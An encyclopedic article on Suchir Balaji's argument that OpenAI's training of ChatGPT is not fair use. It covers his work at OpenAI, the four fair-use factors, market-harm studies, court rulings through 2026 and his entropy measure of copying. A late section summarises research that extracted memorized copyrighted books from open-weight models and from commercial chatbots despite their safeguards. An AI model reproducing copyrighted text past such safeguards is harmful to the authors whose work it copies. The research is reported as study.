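# Suchir Balaji and the argument that AI training is not fair use

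## Balaji's work at OpenAI and the law of fair use

Suchir Balaji (1998–2024) was an American AI researcher who worked for almost four years at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In October 2024, two months after leaving, he told the New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work without permission. AI companies defend such training as fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. His detailed essay *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024), published the same month, applied the four-factor legal test to ChatGPT and concluded that none of the factors seemed to favour the company. Balaji was not a lawyer, but he had helped assemble the text that OpenAI's models learned from. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*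 (Meyer, 2024) observed that employees of AI companies rarely go public with worries about copyright.

### From intern to researcher

Balaji first worked at OpenAI as a summer intern in 2018, while studying computer science at the University of California, Berkeley (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26*). John Schulman, one of the company's founders, recruited him straight out of college for a full-time job (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025, *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*).

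Accounts differ on when Balaji started at OpenAI. Some say 2021, after he graduated, but November 2020 is the better date. Sharma (2024), in *Who was Suchir Balaji, OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco?*, gives that month and dates his degree to 2021, so he presumably started work before receiving it. The Deccan Herald found three years and ten months at OpenAI listed on his LinkedIn profile, and counting back from August 2024 gives the same month.

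The research papers fit the earlier date too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) introduced Codex, a model that writes computer programs. Balaji is one of its 58 authors, well down the list. His authorship shows that he was at OpenAI by mid-2021 and had some part in the work, but it doesn't show more than that.

### WebGPT

His part in WebGPT, one of his first projects, is much clearer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) lists him third among three lead authors, who share equal credit and appear in random order. According to its statement of contributions, he, Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and Schulman jointly led the project, wrote the code, ran all the data collection and experiments, and wrote the paper.

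WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that could look things up on the web. The researchers built a text-only web browser for it. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the part of the page in view, and a few other details. It replied with one command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll or quote a passage. The browser carried out the command and produced a new summary, which was the model's only memory of what it had done. When the model quoted a passage, the browser saved the extract with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model gave the command to stop or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotations. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts.

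GPT-3 did not know these commands, so people had to show it. The team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions, nearly all of them from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They trained GPT-3 to imitate these sessions. Imitation was unlikely to carry the model far beyond the people it copied, so the team also gathered about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a person chose between two of the model's answers to one question. From most of these they trained a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The scores translate into a prediction about human choice:

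P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time.

The best system had the largest version of the model write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it tends to produce higher-scoring answers. Judges preferred the resulting answers 58% of the time, a smaller gain over the imitation-only model.

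Judges preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Nakano and colleagues put more trust in the first figure because the demonstrators had used the same browser as the system and had given references that judges could check. The Reddit answers differed in style, and many questions had drawn only a few low-effort replies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trip up people with common misconceptions, the system did better than GPT-3 but worse than humans. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time.

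O'Brien reports that after Balaji's death, Schulman wrote that Balaji's contributions to WebGPT "were essential" and that the project "wouldn't have succeeded without him". Schulman particularly praised his attention to detail and his eye for subtle bugs and logical errors. A friend and former manager is likely to be generous in a tribute, but the 2021 contribution statement supports the substance of what Schulman wrote.

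In hindsight, the Reddit comparison also matters because a model had used what other people put on the web to write answers that judges preferred to the forum's own. The paper's discussion of risks covers false statements, bias and live web access, but not copyright. The omission is weak evidence of attitudes at the company, since research papers seldom discuss the law, but it is consistent with what Balaji later recalled.

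### The data for GPT-4

Balaji then moved to the huge collections of online writing and other media on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits him in two places, both under pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He is one of 36 people under "Data" and also appears under "Training run babysitting", which means watching over the long computation and dealing with faults. He is not among the core contributors, a group that includes the head of the dataset team and the person who led the sourcing and processing of data. So the credits confirm that he worked on GPT-4's training data, but not which material he handled or whether he had any say in what went in. (Two of the 36 also appear in the report's list of legal staff, so the data work did not go on entirely out of the lawyers' sight.)

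The report barely describes the data. OpenAI described it as a mixture of publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from other companies, and withheld further details, citing competition and safety. "Publicly available" means only that anyone can read the material. Most of what people post online is under copyright from the moment they write it.

### Where the copies are made

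Chen and colleagues described how OpenAI built the dataset for Codex, which gives a clearer view of how such datasets are built. In May 2020, before Balaji joined, OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public collections of software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The team removed some files, including those that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, and kept 159 gigabytes. Software then split the text into tokens, short pieces that the computer handles as numbers, and the model trained on those.

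Downloading makes a complete copy of each file, and converting it into tokens makes another in a different format. The change of format does not help the copier much. According to a legal analysis that the web developer Bjarnason quotes, encoding a work in a more convenient form is itself copying and is not transformative.

In pre-training, the model reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the correct token would have been slightly more probable. The usual measure of error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the error is one bit when p is one half and three bits when p is one eighth. Training lowers the average error across the whole collection.

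After training, the developer keeps a set of parameters. Meyer notes that experts do not think these contain whole copies of the data as such, that the models rarely produce close copies in reply to users, and that the lawsuits mostly target the initial copying. Balaji's essay also opens by granting that generative models seldom produce anything substantially similar to a particular training text, and it places the possible infringement in the copies that training requires. According to Charlesworth (2025), whose law article *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* opposes the companies' position, defenders of fair use acknowledge that developers copy works without permission but argue that the machine learns only information that copyright does not protect. Both sides therefore agree that copying takes place and disagree about whether the law excuses it.

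A second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the pre-trained model into something people can talk to. As in WebGPT, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF changes the model's responses more than its knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-4's performance on exams came mainly from pre-training, and that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions with and without RLHF. Most of the model's knowledge therefore comes from the text that Balaji and his colleagues on the data side collected.

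### The four factors

US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976, which Balaji's essay quotes in full, makes an exception for fair use and offers examples of purposes that may qualify: criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. A purpose on that list does not settle the matter. The court still has to consider four factors:

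1. "The purpose and character of the use", including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education. Courts ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. A review that quotes a novel has a different purpose from the novel.
2. "The nature of the copyrighted work". Creative writing receives stronger protection than factual writing.
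3. How much of the work the copier took, in relation to the whole. Quality counts as well as quantity, so a short extract can weigh heavily if it is the most important part.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The statute assigns no weights to the four fair use factors, and no single factor decides the outcome. Courts balance all four on the facts of each case. For this reason, Balaji said no general statement about generative AI was possible and analyzed only ChatGPT. He thought the fourth and first factors tend to matter most in practice and the second least. Federal judges were already disagreeing about AI training by the summer of 2025, as the law professor Lee (2025) told a Senate subcommittee.

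The first factor is particularly relevant to OpenAI's history. Research is one of the purposes the statute names, while commercial use counts against the copier. A dataset that looks defensible in a laboratory can look much less so once the model trained on it is sold to customers, even though the data is the same.

### Why Balaji left

Balaji said that in the early years he and his colleagues thought of their models as research. With a research project, he told the Times, "you can, generally speaking, train on any data". Hershberger (2024), in *Former OpenAI Staffer Claims AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, adds that staff felt free to do so without worrying about permission. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and GPT-4 became a commercial product. Novelists, newspapers and others began to sue OpenAI and its competitors. After this, O'Brien writes, the work on training data led Balaji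 to question the technology. He came to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law and that chatbots like ChatGPT did society more harm than good.

People who knew Balaji remember the period somewhat differently. Three friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that he grew disillusioned slowly, and one said Balaji complained that the company cared too much about selling software and too little about research. The friends did not recall him raising copyright. Schulman remembered Balaji saying earlier in 2024 that he planned to leave and doubted human-level AI was as close as the rest of the company seemed to believe.

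These accounts can be reconciled. Balaji told O'Brien in late October 2024 that he had a "bag of issues" with OpenAI, including its products' false statements. He also said he had grown more disillusioned after the board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He had settled on copyright because it was the one problem "actually possible to do something about", though he knew his view was unpopular among AI researchers, who are used to taking data from the internet. By his own account, copyright was a real reason for leaving, but it was probably not the only one, and he seems to have kept it largely to himself until he went public.

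Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Balaji's mentors, left that spring, which made Balaji more inclined to leave too. "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company," he told the Times. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* also quotes the remark. Balaji resigned in August 2024, coincidentally on the same day as Schulman, and talked about doing a doctorate and trying less conventional ideas about how to build intelligence.

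## The argument that ChatGPT harms and replaces the works it learned from

Balaji made his argument public on October 23, 2024, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law*, a New York Times article by Cade Metz. Balaji told Metz that chatbots were destroying the commercial viability of the people, businesses and websites that had created their training data. "This is not a sustainable model for the internet ecosystem as a whole," he said.

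The companies argue in their defence that they change the works substantially and do not sell a direct substitute for them. Balaji disputed both points. He said a company could train a model to reproduce its training data exactly or to write text that is in no way a copy. In practice, he said, companies aim for something in between, and the results are "also not fundamentally novel".

OpenAI replied that fair use and long-standing precedent protect its training on publicly available data. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who was then representing Meta in a similar lawsuit, told the paper that most of what chatbots write differs enough from the training data and that close copies are rare. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, pointed out that copyright law predates the AI boom and that no court had yet ruled on technology like ChatGPT. He wanted Congress to step in.

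Lemley and Balaji agree that close copies are rare, so Lemley's point does not fully address Balaji's. Balaji claims that an answer can replace a work without resembling it, and that this should count against the company that copied the work to build the product.

### Lost visitors

The essay begins with factor 4, the effect on the market for the copied work. Balaji could not measure this directly, because OpenAI does not disclose its training data and the effect will vary by source. So he looked for websites that ChatGPT had visibly hurt. His main example was Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

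Balaji relied on *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), by Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen. To estimate how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT, they took daily traffic figures for about a thousand popular websites and built a weighted mix of other sites whose combined traffic had closely matched Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, Stack Overflow's real traffic was about 12% lower than the estimate.

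The researchers also counted new questions by topic. The number fell, especially in topics that ChatGPT handles well, and the average account age of people asking questions rose, which suggests that newcomers were leaving or not joining. Reddit's programming communities showed no similar decline. Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties protected them, since people go to Reddit partly to socialize. The comparison with Reddit makes it less likely that programmers had lost interest in online discussion that winter.

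In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was little help. New questions on Stack Overflow fell from more than 100,000 a month when ChatGPT appeared to a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. This later decline is harder to attribute to ChatGPT alone, because the site had already been shrinking for years and programmers now have many AI tools to choose from.

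This is good evidence that a chatbot can draw people away from a website, but weaker evidence of harm as copyright law defines it. Stack Overflow's users keep the copyright in their answers and let anyone reuse them, with credit, under a Creative Commons licence. Fewer visits cost the company money, but factor 4 concerns the market for the work itself, and the volunteers who wrote the answers were not selling them.

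The 12% figure also doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's effect came from OpenAI copying Stack Overflow. A chatbot that had learned programming from official manuals and licensed textbooks might have drawn away many of the same visitors.

Balaji claimed only that ChatGPT can affect the market for its training data. He wrote that he was not saying it had trained on Stack Overflow, or that the effects were bad. He also cited Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares dropped 40%, by his figure, after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. Chegg sells its answers, so it fits the legal test better than a free forum does. But the drop in its share price reflects what investors expected, and doesn't show how many customers left or whether copying contributed.

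### Lost licence fees

The second kind of harm in the essay is lost licensing income, which an owner can suffer without losing visitors. OpenAI, Google and other developers had signed deals to train on material from Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp. Balaji wondered why they would pay if training were fair use, but he put little weight on that. He mainly argued that a market for training data now existed, so a developer who trained without a licence deprived the owner of income.

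Companies may pay to license data that the law might let them use without permission, because a licence can give them fast, well-organized access, including to material that is not on the open web, and can help them avoid a lawsuit. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that licences bought for those reasons do not establish a broader market, and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, filed the brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in support of neither side.

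The argument also risks being circular. Any unlicensed use costs the owner a fee they could have asked for, even when a critic quotes two lines in a review. If every such loss counted, factor 4 would weigh against every copier. The loss should count only if the owner had a right to the fee. But the owner has that right only if the use is not fair, which is what the court is trying to decide.

Courts have partly solved this problem. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind New York's federal judges, considered an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a central clearing house. The court counted the lost fees as harm, but only because the market for these licences was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Balaji relied on deals that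 companies had actually signed, which fits that rule well.

The same court has also held that owners cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use merely by offering to license it. The licensing argument therefore depends on whether training is transformative, which courts consider under factor 1.

### What ChatGPT's answers are for

Balaji began his analysis of factor 1, the purpose and character of the use, with *Folsom v. Marsh*, the 1841 case from which American fair use descends. An author had taken several hundred pages from a large edition of George Washington's writings to make a shorter life of Washington. The judge, Joseph Story, distinguished a reviewer who quotes a book to criticize it from someone who takes its most important parts to "supersede the use of the original work". Balaji read this as a distinction between uses that substitute for the original and uses that don't.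 A harsh review may hurt a book's sales without serving as a substitute for it.

He then turned to the Google Books case of 2015, in which the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short snippets in search results. The court found that Google's purpose was highly transformative and that the snippets were not a significant market substitute for the books. Balaji's third case was *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines. The Supreme Court held that the two uses had substantially the same purpose, and that when a new use shares the original's purpose and is commercial, factor 1 will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

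Balaji admitted that this test is awkward to apply to ChatGPT, because it is hard to name "the purpose" of a product that does so many things, let alone of the whole internet. He therefore asked instead whether ChatGPT hurts its sources by producing substitutes for them, or only indirectly, as a critic might. This question is easier to answer, and *Warhol* gives some support for asking it, since the Supreme Court tied factor 1 to the problem of substitution. However, this approach nearly merges the first and fourth factors, so proof of substitution counts twice.

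Balaji's example was the question of why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004, which puzzles many new programmers. (Computers store numbers in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, so the result is slightly off.) He compared ChatGPT's answer with one from Stack Overflow. The wording was not substantially similar, but either answer would satisfy the person asking. He added that substitution comes in degrees. A reader willing to think a little could also make do with an explanation of why 0.2 and 0.4 don't add up neatly, or of how floating-point numbers work in general.

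This example raises the most serious objection to Balaji's argument. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas or methods, so anyone may learn how floating-point arithmetic works from one author and write a competing explanation in their own words. As Balaji moves further along his scale of substitutes, the answers share less beyond the underlying idea.

The Google Books ruling discusses almost the same situation as Balaji's programming example. The judges imagined a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds the year in a snippet, and no longer needs the book. Its author may lose a sale, but the court held that this loss does not count, because the student took a historical fact and nobody owns facts. Balaji quoted the court's conclusion that the snippets did not replace the "protected aspects of the originals", but he did not address how the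 limit to "protected" aspects affects his example. *Folsom* doesn't help him here either, because the later author in that case had reprinted the earlier book's text.

Balaji could reply, though his essay does not spell this out, that a developer has to copy works to train a model, while a person can learn from them without copying. Once a company has to justify its copies, a court could reasonably consider all the commercial harm that followed from them, including harm from answers that would be lawful if a person had written them. Much of the legal argument since 2024 has been about whether courts should consider harm this broadly.

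On factor 2, the nature of the copied work, Balaji wrote only that copyright protects most online material to some degree, so this factor was unlikely to strongly support OpenAI. His own programming example involves the kind of factual, technical material that copyright protects least.

### How judges have treated purpose

No US court had decided whether fair use covers AI training when Balaji wrote. The Copyright Office, which advises Congress but cannot bind judges, published its analysis in May 2025. Two federal judges in California ruled on the question that June, days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors sued the developer of the Claude models. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models.

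Both judges rejected Balaji's view of factor 1. William Alsup, in *Bartz*, found training on the authors' books exceedingly transformative and compared the model to a reader who studies other writers to write something different. Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey*, reasoned that people read books for entertainment or instruction, while Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit, translate, write code and do much else. Balaji had asked whether the finished product does the same job as its sources, but the judges gave more weight to what the developer did with the copies.

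Critics think this stretches the word "transformative". Copyhype's *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025) objects to Alsup's description of the technology as "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". It argues that to be transformative in copyright law, a use must relate back to the original work, as a parody or a review does, and that technical novelty isn't enough. Charlesworth also rejects AI companies' comparison to Google Books and earlier technology cases. Balaji never argued that a use has to comment on the original. That argument would have strengthened his essay, because it doesn't depend on showing that ChatGPT's answers compete with anything.

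The Copyright Office took a position between Balaji's and the judges'. It expected that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but it treated transformativeness as a matter of degree. In its view, training a model to produce material that appeals to the same audience for the same purpose as the originals is at best modestly transformative, which is close to Balaji's reading of *Warhol*.

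The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training gives his argument more support. In September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* for three judges of the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival service that took questions in plain language and returned passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, with questions based on thousands of Westlaw headnotes. The court held that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

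Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the judges as allowing that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help people find law, so the court called the use minimally transformative at best. Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) adds that the court distinguished Google Books because Google's search tool could lead readers to the books, while Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. Ross could have written its questions from the roughly ten million free court opinions it had, but it copied the headnotes because that was easier.

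### How they have treated market harm

The *Ross* ruling bears on the programming example. Ross's customers received passages of public law that nobody owns, with none of Westlaw's wording in them. Brinsa reports that the court still decided the market harm factor in Thomson Reuters's favor, because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. So a court can find harmful substitution even when a product's output contains no protected expression. Balaji's argument needed this to be possible, and the Google Books example seemed to rule it out.

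OpenAI can point to large differences from Ross. Ross made one product for one market, advertised it against Westlaw and won over some of Westlaw's customers. ChatGPT answers questions about nearly everything, and most of its sources are not its direct rivals. Montgomery-Reeves called the Ross dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative AI.

The California judges disagreed about competition from new writing. Alsup saw no harm that copyright law recognizes. He wrote that the authors' complaint was like objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing books. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because a person taught to write cannot produce endless competing works in moments. He thought the strongest case against AI developers was market dilution, in which large numbers of machine-written works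 reduce demand for human ones without copying their expression. He expected that in many circumstances this would make unlicensed training illegal, but Meta won because the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. The Copyright Office also accepted dilution as a form of harm, while admitting that this was uncharted territory.

Dilution resembles Balaji's argument, though he did not use the term. He mostly described one answer replacing another, while Chhabria described the volume of generated text. Both would count harm from text that does not itself infringe copyright. Balaji also saw the need for data, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had failed to supply. But the Stack Overflow study would not have won their case, because an author has to show damage to the market for books, and traffic to a programming forum is little evidence of that.

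Sag doubts that dilution belongs in copyright law. Copyright gives rights to individual owners, and Sag considers those rights a poor fit for a speculative harm to writers as a group. Sag is more open to treating "indirect expressive substitution" as market harm in some circumstances.

Both California judges rejected the argument that lost licence fees count as market harm. Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market in licences for this kind of training, and Chhabria dismissed the theory as circular. The Copyright Office sided with Balaji, but only where licensing is available or likely to become feasible.

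In *Ross*, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left market harm to a jury, then changed his mind in February 2025. His later opinion, quoted in *AI training, copyright infringement and fair use* (Sookman, 2025), called "data to train legal AIs" an obvious potential market. The appeals court agreed that such a market counts. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court found the market for headnotes as training text to be "rapidly developing" and noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on them. It did not matter to the court that no outside company had yet bought a licence.

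The courts' different findings on transformativeness help explain these results. The California judges had found the training highly transformative, and copyright owners cannot demand fees for transformative uses. The Third Circuit had found almost nothing transformative, so it could count the licensing fees. Balaji's licensing argument therefore probably depends on his argument about purpose, and the two rulings on large language models went against him on that point.

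None of these decisions binds the New York court hearing the main cases against OpenAI, where the parties were still arguing over fair use in late 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reach of the *Ross* reasoning almost immediately. *Bartz* will not produce an appeal ruling on the question, because Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion after Alsup separately found that fair use did not cover the pirated books it had kept in its library.

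## The argument about how much of a work reaches the model's answers

Factor 3 concerns how much of a work the copier took. Balaji left it until last because it needed the most technical treatment, and he saw two ways to read it. Developers train models on complete works, so the factor weighs against fair use if it applies to inputs. It could favour OpenAI if it applies to outputs, because the model's answers almost never copy those works.

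Balaji thought it was a mistake to count only exact copies in the output. If copyright covered only exact wording, anyone could escape it by making small changes. He argued that copyright protects the author's creative choices. A collage artist gains rights over the arrangement of the pictures but not over the pictures themselves. Similarly, a novelist chooses and arranges words rather than inventing them. A model's answer could therefore take many of an author's choices without repeating a sentence, and Balaji proposed a way to count those choices.

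### Choices measured in bits

His method comes from information theory, which measures choices in bits, the same unit used for a model's errors in pre-training. The more predictable a choice is, the fewer bits it carries. The entropy of a source, H, is the average over all its options, where p is the probability of each:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. English is also fairly predictable, since a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

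Mutual information measures how much two things share. For an original work X and a new work Y, it is:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the new work before anyone sees the original, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Balaji divided the shared information by the information in the original and called the result relative mutual information (RMI):

RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

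Suppose the original is a record of two coin tosses and the new work repeats the first toss. The original holds two bits, the new work shares one of them, and the RMI is 50%. (The essay's formulas were images, which stored copies lack, so the versions here are reconstructions from its definitions in words.)

For a chatbot, X is the training data and Y is a collection of the model's outputs. H(Y|X) is easy to estimate, because a trained model gives a probability for every token it might write. H(Y) is not. It describes the outputs of models trained on every dataset the developer might have collected, and nobody can train all of those. Balaji therefore assumed that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). Putting H(X) in place of H(Y) then gives a minimum for the RMI:

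RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

He had reasons for the assumption. A model that fits its training data perfectly writes text exactly as varied as that data. So does a model that memorizes its data, when averaged over all the datasets it might have memorized. A poorly fitted model adds noise, which can push H(Y) higher. The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes, with a minimum of 0% for a model whose writing is as unpredictable as real English and 100% for one that can only recite its training data.

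### Shakespeare and ChatGPT

Balaji first tried the idea on a model whose training text he knew. He took GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, trained it further on some of Shakespeare's works, and prompted it with "First Citizen:", the name of the first speaker in *Coriolanus*. After one pass through the text, the model wrote unpredictable, original and incoherent lines. After five passes, it mixed memorized passages with new ones. After ten, it reproduced the opening of the play. The model's uncertainty fell as its copying increased, as the measure requires.

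OpenAI agrees that repetition causes copying. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which asks the New York court to rule against a group of book authors without a trial, calls duplicated text one of the most significant causes of memorization. The company has removed duplicates from its training data since at least 2019. It started catching near-duplicates with GPT-3, and for later models it also looked for phrases that recur across many documents, such as passages that book reviews often quote. It also avoids reusing an excerpt until the model has worked through the whole training set. Training a model on a few plays ten times therefore shows how memorization happens, but it doesn't measure how much ChatGPT memorizes.

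Balaji then examined a handful of ChatGPT's answers. He expected their entropy to be low because of RLHF, the training stage that uses human ratings. RLHF is meant partly to reduce false statements, which randomness in word choice often causes. He wrote that a model with no randomness could avoid false statements entirely, but it would work like a database of its training text. From the entropy of the answers, he estimated that 73% to 94% of the output corresponded to information in the training data. He also concluded that ChatGPT had memorized its jokes, because it produced them with almost no variation.

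In the Shakespeare test, Balaji used 0.95 bits per character for English, the middle of Shannon's range. A score of 73% therefore means the output had an entropy of about 0.26 bits per character, since 1 − 0.26/0.95 is roughly 0.73. The same output would score about 57% if English carried 0.6 bits per character and about 80% if it carried 1.3, so uncertainty about the entropy of English alone can move the result by more than 20 percentage points.

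### Problems with the measure

A model that answers "yes" to every question shows a more basic problem. Its output is completely predictable, so H(Y|X) is zero and the formula gives 100%. But the model would answer "yes" whatever data it had trained on, so its output carries no information about the data and its true RMI is zero. The formula fails because Balaji assumes H(Y) is at least as large as H(X), and here H(Y) is zero.

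RLHF pushes ChatGPT somewhat in this direction, because it rewards a certain style of answer whatever the training text was like. Balaji acknowledged that his percentages would be too high if RLHF brought H(Y) below H(X), though he still saw a clear correlation between low entropy and use of the training data. That correlation can fail badly when a model refuses a request. OpenAI trains its models to turn down requests for copyrighted text. If a model refuses in nearly the same words each time, the refusal scores close to 100% on the formula, even though the user has received none of the book.

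An answer can also be predictable because of the conversation. If a user pastes in a paragraph and asks ChatGPT to repeat it, the reply will have almost no entropy, but the words came from the user. The same applies when ChatGPT looks up a web page and reports what it found. Even an ordinary question narrows the possible replies, since anyone who correctly names the capital of France will write "Paris". Human answers to questions are therefore more predictable than English in general, and a fair comparison would set ChatGPT's answers against human answers to the same questions.

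The percentages also measure how much of the output came from the original, while factor 3 concerns how much of the original was copied. In the example of the two coin tosses, the shortcut formula gives 100% because everything in the copy comes from the original, but the copy contains only half of the original. The difference can be much larger with real text. If both have the same entropy per character, a 100-character answer can carry at most 0.1% of the information in a 100,000-character book, even if it quotes the book word for word.

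Balaji could answer that Y stands for a collection of outputs, and that millions of answers together might contain a large part of a book. The Google Books case offers some precedent for adding outputs together. The plaintiffs combined snippets to recover as much as 16% of a book, and the court considered that total before ruling for Google. But the essay scored only a few short answers and did not estimate a total. X is also the entire training dataset, so the result does not measure how much of any one author's work reached users.

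Even a perfect measurement of shared information would include things that copyright does not protect. OpenAI's brief gives the example of a model that learns from thousands of texts that John Adams was the second US president. The model can state this with near certainty, and so with very low entropy, without using any author's expression. Balaji treated all the information in a text as the product of its author's choices, but grammar and facts determine many of those choices. Because entropy doesn't distinguish facts from expression, it can't test the defence, criticized by Charlesworth, that models learn only unprotected information.

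The authors suing OpenAI say that the models take expression too. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that training encodes an author's syntax, sentence structure and word choice, and quotes an internal OpenAI presentation that described the training objective as making the "models want to regurgitate" their training text. OpenAI replies that it judges pre-training mainly by how well the model predicts text it has never seen, and a model that had only memorized its data would do badly at that. These accounts are compatible, because training rewards a model for predicting the exact next word, and over a huge collection the model gets better at this mostly by learning general patterns.

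Balaji called his analysis "pretty rough" and described exact measurement as an open research problem. He claimed only that the outputs contained more than a trivial amount of copyrighted information, so that even the interpretation more favorable to OpenAI would not clearly support fair use. That claim doesn't depend on the percentages, and researchers have since tested it more directly by searching for authors' actual words.

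### Books that models have memorized

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) studied models whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers found that Meta's Llama 3 and later models had memorized some books about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimates. The books included old classics and popular works still under copyright, by writers such as George R.R. Martin, J.K. Rowling and J.R.R. Tolkien. The researchers reconstructed one heavily memorized book by giving a model a single passage and letting it continue from its own output. They caution that their main experiments extracted short pieces separately, and that heavy memorization does not guarantee that a whole book can be reconstructed.

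The reconstruction undermines a view Meyer reported in 2024, that a model's parameters do not contain whole copies of its training data. For at least one book, a model's parameters came close enough to containing a whole copy that the model could generate the book's text.

Commercial chatbots have more safeguards, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that these can fail. The study tested four commercial models on fourteen books. In most cases it obtained near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter, but the output then often drifted from the book. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, continuing the text typically cost less than a dollar. The researchers describe their results as a loose lower bound for those particular books and do not rank the models.

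These findings support Balaji's view that the outputs can contain a meaningful amount of the originals. But they concern specific books and prompts designed to extract their text, so they don't show that a figure like 73% applies to an everyday answer about programming or the weather.

### Copies in real conversations

Word-for-word copying seems to be very rare in everyday use. OpenAI's expert searched 95 million ChatGPT outputs, from a sample of 20 million conversations, for text from the 212 books in the authors' case. He found 14 matches, a rate of 0.00007% of conversations. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors' side searched a larger sample of 108 million conversations, which partly overlapped with OpenAI's, and found 31 matches.

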